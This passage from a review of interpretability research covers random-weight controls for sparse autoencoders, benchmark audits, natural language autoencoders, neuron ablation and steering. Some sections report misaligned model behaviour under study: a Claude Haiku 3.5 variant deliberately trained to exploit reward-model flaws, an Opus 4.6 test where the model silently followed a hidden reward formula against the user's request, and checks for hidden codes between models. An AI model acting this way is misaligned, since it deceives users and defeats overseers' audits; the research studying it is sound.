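Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the opposite control. They kept the language models trained and held parts of the SAE at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. The team built three partly random versions:

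- In the *frozen decoder* version, the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)
- In the *frozen encoder* version, the weights that determine what activates each feature are random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

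They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first was explained variance, the share of the variation in the original vectors that the SAE reproduces. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features and used each label to distinguish 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that did not. In sparse probing, a classifier predicted a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most relevant feature. Causal editing tested whether changing features could make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the other facts it gives about Paris.

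The best partly random version scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. On sparse probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. These figures take the best random version separately for each measure, and no single version did this well on all of them. The results for one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B show the differences:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
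|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team repeated the comparison on another layer and another language model, training each SAE three times. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training therefore usually helped, though often only slightly.

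A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. The versions that nearly matched the trained SAE on interpretability had a fully trained encoder, so their result is less surprising than it looks. The frozen encoder is a harder test for labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still a substantial number of readable features for an encoder that learned only thresholds.

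The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can then have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity with the learned direction to about 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so most of the performance did not depend on the extra freedom to learn.

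The causal editing score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. On the second layer and the second language model, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Near-ties between versions there probably mean that none of them could edit well.

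### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers cannot use a real network to measure how many of them an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial vectors from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector from about 20 of them. They matched the SAEs' settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

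In the more realistic version, some features appeared in about one vector in 16 and others in one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A feature that appears once in 300,000 vectors contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to make the SAE represent it.

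Rarity does not explain all the missed features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, another type of SAE, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining 67% of the variance. An SAE can evidently reconstruct vectors quite well without finding the features they were built from. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real language models.

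Korznikov and colleagues present this as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs are useless. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE also train the three partly random versions and report the gap between them and the new SAE on each measure.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of the salmon's brain whose signals correlated with the photographs, but they had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 1,000 regions unrelated to the photographs and accept any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, they should expect about 50 false discoveries.

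*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. It cites studies in which probes, SAEs, methods that highlight influential inputs, and even causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. It also gives a small example, running 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights. Several of the main axes of variation in the copy's latent vectors correlated with the sentences' sentiment at the usual 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

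A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but not results like those of Heap and colleagues, where the effect is large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network. Comparing such results with chance is a mistake, because a network can carry information about its input without having learned anything. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends testing each finding against a suitable alternative network. A network with entirely random weights shows what the architecture and the input contribute without training. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate a layer's vectors at random or use a snapshot from early in training, depending on what they want to rule out.

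The paper calls this test "a low bar", because a finding can pass it and still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The invented London neuron was a mild case. "Mentions of London" and "British places" both predicted its activity fairly well, although only the second predicts activity for Edinburgh. More data of the same kind may not settle such a case, and researchers may need to restrict the explanations they allow or test the network with different questions. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, and stating its uncertainty and the questions it should answer correctly.

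### Which benchmarks can researchers trust?

If random features score well, the scores may be flawed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. It checked how much each score varied when the same test was repeated on the same SAE, whether scores improved as SAEs trained, and whether they tracked the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data with known features.

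Two measures failed badly, and Chanin advises against using either. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting features can remove a bias from a probe, such as a learned link between being a doctor and being male. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting features damages the probe for one class without damaging the probes for related classes. With 500 features deleted at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. On the artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built directly from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

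Korznikov and colleagues did not use these two measures, so their results do not depend on the worst part of the benchmark. They used the sparse probing test, which tracked true quality reasonably well on the artificial data but is noisy. On the SAE that Chanin examined, scores from two single runs of the one-feature version had to differ by at least 0.035 to count as reliably different, which is more than the 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the best random version. A newer variant of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable measure in the audit.

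Automated label scores were fairly stable from run to run, but Chanin could not check whether they measure the right thing. The check needs artificial features whose true identity researchers know, and those features have no text for a language model to describe. The measure that bears most directly on readable labels is therefore one of the two that the audit could not validate in this way. (The other was causal editing, which requires a real language model.)

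### Scores that do separate trained from untrained

For image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found measures on which random features score poorly, reported in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They start from photographs in which people have already marked concepts, such as the colours and patterns of a bird's plumage. As in Network Dissection, they look for features that coincide with these marks, but they compare whole images instead of areas within an image and can combine several features for one concept.

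The agreement score for one concept is F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of images that have the concept and activate the feature, b is the number that only activate the feature, and c is the number that only have the concept. If 50 images show a striped belly and a feature is active on 30 of them and on 10 others, its score is 60 / (60 + 10 + 20) = 0.67. The method picks the feature that matches the concept best, then looks for one that covers the remaining images, and stops when another feature would not improve the total.

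A match might still come from something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the background typical of a species. The team therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute, for instance a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. They then checked whether the matching features changed in the right direction:

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem.

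Δadd is the share of pairs in which the features for the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Δrem is the same difference for the removed attribute's features, and it should be negative. For example, if the "spotted" features switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, while the "plain" features switch on in 10 and off in 50, then Δadd is 0.55, Δrem is −0.40 and the TAPAScore is 0.95. Features that switch on and off independently of the edit score about zero.

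Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on response to the edits, while trained SAEs scored well above zero. Agreement scores were also clearly lower for the untrained SAEs and random activations. The three existing measures that Klotz and colleagues tested did not reliably separate these groups, and an untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one of them. As the dictionaries of TopK SAEs grew, their features agreed better with the bird annotations but responded less well to the edits. Agreement rose because having more features made it easier to find one that happened to coincide with a concept.

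The TAPAScore succeeds where label scores fail partly because it tests whether any feature follows a concept that people chose in advance, whereas a labelling model starts from the feature and can produce any words that fit. However, the score covers only concepts that someone has annotated, and bad annotations make it unreliable.

The controls in this study were also easier than those used by Heap or Korznikov and their colleagues. The image model was always trained, and the untrained SAE had learned nothing, whereas each of Korznikov's random versions had learned something. It is not yet known whether the TAPAScore would separate a trained image model from a random one, which might also react consistently to a change from plain to spotted feathers.

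### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers have to label the features that an SAE finds, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes each latent vector directly in several short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

The autoencoder consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a latent vector h in place of a token and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector,

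L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output and E is the average over many vectors and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained,

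FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average vector. If always guessing the average leaves an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor leaves 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Two untrained copies could not use a raw vector, so the process begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the corresponding vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the guesses. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training begins.

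The loss does not require a description to be true. Suppose a verbaliser writes an accurate description z for a reconstructor AR to read, and π is a rule that swaps descriptions, so that texts about dogs become texts about cats and vice versa. A second verbaliser could write π(z) instead, and a second reconstructor could undo the swap before reading. It would compute AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z), so the loss would be the same. Only the warm start and a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far favour the true descriptions.

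### Evidence from edits and audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence that the descriptions are informative. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's own vector at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the line often ended in "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were garbled.

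Adding a vector made from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. When the team edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit mentioned no particular answer, so it seems to have changed something the model used in choosing. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

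An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the foreign language long before the answer began, as though the user were not a native English speaker. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

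In a more systematic test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect the model's odd behaviours to their common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of such behaviours they found.

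This success is good evidence that the tool is useful for auditing, but weaker evidence about what any particular vector contains. The verbaliser was a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had its own memory of the Oxford study. Even if a vector contained only a weak signal about reward models, the verbaliser could have supplied the rest from that memory.

### False claims

Descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the topic right but named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this pattern to be typical. In the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about finer details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction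 improved.

Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The team advises users to look for recurring themes in the descriptions and to confirm anything important by other means. These error rates cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Claims that the model was planning or suspected something can't be checked this way because there is no text to compare them with.

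The team also tested whether the two models had developed a hidden code in the wording. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This makes a code based on exact words or their order unlikely. It does not rule out a code in the content, like the one that swaps dogs and cats, because paraphrasing or translating a false description leaves it false in the same way.

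### Starting from false descriptions

Later in 2026, a separate team tested how much the warm start affects whether the descriptions are true. They used Anthropic's code to train natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the guesses that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the first experiment, the team added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the second, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its guesses. Mentions of the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Such remarks take up space in a description of limited length without helping to rebuild the vector, so training favored descriptions without them.

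In the third experiment, Claude wrote descriptions that were deliberately false but related to the text. After the main training, another Claude model judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. It counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

| Warm start | FVE before main training | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
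| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that began with false descriptions reconstructed the vectors almost as well as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A high FVE is therefore not evidence that the descriptions are true. Training also improved the control's reconstructions, but the share of its claims that were plausible fell by almost two-thirds.

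The team offers two explanations, which may both be right. One is that a few true fragments carry most of the information. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about that word matters far more for reconstruction than the others. An autoencoder that started from the final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, as in the swap of dogs and cats, and the reconstructor learns to decode them.

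The study used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for that model. Even the study's control made far fewer true claims than the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The gap between how well an autoencoder reconstructs and how often its claims are true may well carry over, though, because the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made many more true claims with a lower FVE (0.61).

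If the first explanation is right, it also limits what the FVE can show about the themes that Anthropic tells users to look for. In the Qwen experiments, the paragraphs about the wider text contributed little to the reconstruction, so the score hardly depended on whether they were true. Support for a theme has to come from other evidence, as it did when Anthropic searched the training data and found the mistranslated examples.

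## Does a labelled vector affect the output as its label suggests?

A label such as "beds" describes when a feature is active, but it also suggests what the feature does. Removing a beds feature from an image network should make the network worse at recognising bedrooms, and amplifying one in a language model should make the model write about beds. Either prediction can fail even when the label accurately describes when the feature is active, because activity depends only on the computation that leads up to the feature.

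### Removing selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether image networks depend more on units that respond mainly to one class of image than on units with no clear preference. They measured the preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average activity on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that is active only on cats scores 1.

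The team then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much worse the network became on test images. In a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet, selective units were no more important than unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on studying highly selective units could be misleading.

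Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. One of its units responded to beds, and removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

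Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the units in the same layer. The largest of 365 changes will look big partly by chance, since each class had only 200 test images. As a control, the team rotated the layer's vectors at random and removed the resulting directions one at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when the team removed real units, so chance does not explain the whole effect. Removing more selective units also tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-hit class. Given the visual concepts that a unit matched, a simple classifier correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 39% of units.

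The two sets of results are compatible because they support different claims. A unit for beds helps the network recognise places with beds, as its label suggests, but has little effect on the other classes. Morcos and colleagues had shown that a selective unit is not especially important to the network as a whole.

### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation can miss the importance of a feature that has a backup. Suppose the invented review classifier stored sentiment in two identical coordinates and added them together. Removing either one would leave every output unchanged, but removing both would leave the network unable to respond to sentiment. Ablating a unit after training also doesn't show whether the network could have learned to do without it, because the whole network was trained with that unit present.

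Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity while the network was learning. Training normally minimises a measure of prediction error. They minimised

prediction error − α × average selectivity,

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. With α at −1, average selectivity in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity was down to 0.12, and got worse below about 0.10. In a CIFAR-10 network, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 20 and lose only about two points of accuracy. Encouraging selectivity did much more harm. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell to about 25% at the strongest setting.

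Penalizing selectivity in single units might only move it into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that the penalty lowered this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, which suggests that it mostly reduced selectivity rather than moving it.

These experiments show that image networks can classify well without many class-selective units. The selective units in an ordinary network may still contribute to its output, because the penalty produced a different network that may have solved the task differently. The index also measures selectivity only for the classes the network has to tell apart, so a unit that responds to curves or fur could have a clear label and a low score.

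*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper, describes testable claims about such units. If a network relies on its curve neurons, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for neurons that are more selective for curves. If the network relies on a combination of neurons instead, removing the direction that combines them should do more damage than removing any single neuron. The bed unit passes a test of the first kind.

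### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a language model on tens of millions of Amazon reviews and found that one neuron, which became known as the sentiment neuron, strongly predicted whether a review was favourable. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much predicting sentiment depended on this neuron. They ran the language model on reviews and trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from the latent vector at the end of each review.

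On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time with all the neurons, 91.9% without the sentiment neuron, and 88.5% with that neuron alone. On three other collections of reviews, leaving out the neuron lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Most of 1,000 classifiers, each trained on 100 randomly chosen neurons, did better than the one using only the sentiment neuron. The label "sentiment" fits the neuron well, but many other neurons together carry the same information.

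This ablation removed the neuron from the inputs of a retrained classifier and left the language model unchanged. It shows that the classifier can do without the neuron, but it doesn't test whether the language model can. Radford and colleagues had already intervened on the language model itself. When they fixed the neuron at a positive or negative value during generation, the model wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. So changing the neuron can have the effect its label suggests, even though sentiment is easy to read from the rest of the vector.

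Another of Donnelly and Roegiest's tests showed that the final latent vector as a whole reflects the sentiment of the last few words much more than the label "the sentiment of the review" implies. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Treebank, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. When they used the average of the latent vectors over the whole review instead of the final one, accuracy with the extra word was 89.1%. The problem had not shown up on the unaltered reviews, presumably because most reviews end in the same tone as the rest.

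### An audit of GPT-4's labels

These studies dealt with classes or with one well-known neuron. In 2023, a project used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which made it possible to check labels in bulk. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checks them in two modes, observational and intervention.

In the observational mode, they treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on every string the label covers and on no others. Roughly 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6% of the model, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and they tested a random 300 of these. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted, and they put these into sentences to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

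Across the 300 audited neurons, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings its label covered (a precision of 0.64), and the label covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (a recall of 0.50). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia. A higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with better audit results.

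The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, so some of the missing recall may come from weak activations that hardly affect the model. Weak activations cannot explain low precision, though. If a neuron labelled "days of the week" does not activate on "Thursday", the label is too broad.

Huang and colleagues also explained how such labels could have scored so well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score came from ten excerpts, five of which had the neuron's strongest activations, while the other five were random. The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", where the label is right. The error comes to light only if "2001" appears in one of the random five. If a share n of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is

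1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n.

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance is 0.5%. The label would get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time, even though half of what it covers is wrong.

The intervention mode tests whether the neuron carries the labelled concept to the output. The researchers save the neuron's activation as the model completes "The year after 2000 is", then replace the neuron's activation with the saved one as the model completes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

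The team applied this kind of swap to neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's confidence in the relevant label and swapped the top 1% together, then the top 6%, the top 12% and so on. For comparison, they swapped the same number of random neurons, and the same number of neurons whose activity correlated best with the relevant words in the test prompts.

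Neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the concept did about as well as random ones. Only the neurons labelled for numbers did better, and they still fell far short of those the team had picked by correlation. Swapping all the neurons had a clear effect on every task, and in the first layer the best-correlated 20% accounted for 80% of that effect. The network evidently had neurons that carried these concepts, but GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to which ones. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron produced the expected change.

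A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a neuron could detect numbers for some purpose other than converting units. Huang and colleagues accept that another task might have shown an effect. They also point out that many labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30% contain the words "related to", and it is unclear whether a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta.

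This audit used an old model and old labels. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues used newer labels to repair much of the damage from removing a neuron, but their test doesn't show whether the neuron pushes the output towards what the label names. A label could perfectly predict when a neuron is active, and how strongly, without indicating how the neuron affects the output.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

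*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When researchers amplify it, the model tends to produce words about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is a good label alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

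There is a quick way to estimate what a direction promotes. In its last step, a language model multiplies the residual stream vector h by a table U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score. Adding a direction v with strength α changes the scores to

U(h + αv) = Uh + αUv,

leaving aside a normalisation step. The largest entries of Uv therefore belong to the tokens that the direction promotes most. Researchers call this the logit lens. It captures only the direct effect on the output and ignores anything that later layers do with v, so it tends to be less reliable for early layers.

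Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used the logit lens to sort SAE features. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that it promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the tokens which activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature. They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and calculated

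P = (1 − r/V) × p,

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P over its value without amplification. It is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the listed tokens.

The two scores were rarely high for the same feature. In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third mostly showed the reverse. Features in between scored low on both, but they may still be important, since neither score would detect a feature that works mainly through what later layers do with it.

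A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 promoted the word "hair" and had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The model may use the first feature to register that it has just read "primary". That would explain why amplifying the feature produced "school", which often follows "primary". Someone who expected text about "primary" would conclude that the feature doesn't work. Other features had similar effects; for example, one for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "mission" made it write "statement". A feature can thus have an accurate label and still affect the output differently from how the label suggests.

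### Do sparse autoencoder features steer well?

Steering is a demanding test of a label, because the output has to change in the right way and still make sense. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE features with other ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a concept in their answers. They took the concepts from existing automatic labels of SAE features, 500 for each layer they tested. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

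3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further on examples). SAE features were not competitive, and also did worse than simpler methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

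Arad and colleagues thought the choice of features was part of the problem. They repeated the test on the larger model without the features that had low output scores. The table gives their results alongside those of Wu and colleagues. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, a method from *AxBench*, learns a direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
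|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as nearly threefold, which is true relative to the original SAE scores. But their own run scored higher than the original before they dropped any features, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the model that rates the answers is inconsistent. Compared with that run, dropping features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Dropping a feature also removes its concept from the average, so the SAE scores in the last row cover fewer concepts than those for the other methods.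 Some of the remaining concepts may have been easier for every method.

Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs on different grounds in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured how much of each post it was active on, then looked for the tag that this measure predicted best. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

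With features and labels chosen this way, steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* on several of the sites but remained below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen measured only how well the answers included the concept, most of the gap to prompting disappeared. The gap must therefore come mainly from poorer fluency and instruction following, which fits their description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

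The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score comes from other concepts, and a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many automatic labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels. However, the selected features steered better than random ones even under their original automatic labels, so easier wording does not fully explain the improvement. The low scores in *AxBench* reflected poor labels and poorly chosen features as well as the limits of SAEs.

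The two defences differ on what makes a feature good for steering. Arad and colleagues concluded that a feature's activity on inputs is a poor guide to how well it steers, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen selected features mainly by their activity and found that leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. The kind of activity may explain this disagreement. A feature that is active on the word "primary" tracks a single token, but one that stays active through much of a post about baseball tracks a topic. Text usually stays on the same topic, so a label based on the topic feature's input would also describe its output. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

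### Labels written from effects

Researchers who want a label to describe what a feature does can write it from the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways. The first only inspects the weights. A language model reads the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature and the 50 that it ranks lowest, and writes a label. The second intervenes on the model being studied. The researchers hold the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and record which tokens' scores change most on average.

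They compared these labels with ordinary ones, written from the inputs that activate a feature most. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the labelled feature and two random others, and a judge model used the label to pick the text produced by amplifying the labelled feature.

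Ordinary labels usually did better on inputs and effect-based labels on outputs, while labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. Even with the best labels, the judge picked the right text only about two-thirds of the time for residual-stream features and 45–50% of the time for MLP features, compared with a third of the time by guessing. This test is also fairly easy, because a label only has to fit its own feature better than it fits two random features.

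The team read the input-based and effect-based labels for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war, and for another 23%, the effect-based label named a broader concept. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection. One of these features had an input-based label about notable places and organisations and an effect-based label about self-reflection and purpose. Passing both tests is evidently not enough to establish which description is right.

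Effect-based labels can also help with "dead" SAE features. No text in the researchers' collection activates these features, so ordinary labelling has no examples to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 dead features, using the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. In most of these cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Many of the features had seemed dead only because the collection lacked the right text.

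Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary. A feature that records the model's position in a text may not promote any natural group of words, so its effect would be hard to recognise from a list of tokens. Averaging over random passages can also hide an effect that appears only in certain contexts. A neuron that promoted different names in different contexts would be much harder to label from its outputs than the Llama neuron that adds the name "John".

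## If a concept can be decoded from a vector, does the network use it?

A network may not use a concept that a probe can decode from one of its vectors. High probe accuracy shows only that this kind of probe can extract the concept from the vector. The test doesn't involve the layers after the vector, so deleting them wouldn't change the accuracy. In the invented review classifier, a probe can decode topic perfectly from h2, even though h2 never affects the output.

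To find out, researchers have to intervene on the vector. But if moving it along the probe's direction has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the direction that best predicts a concept is often a poor one to intervene along.

### Control tasks

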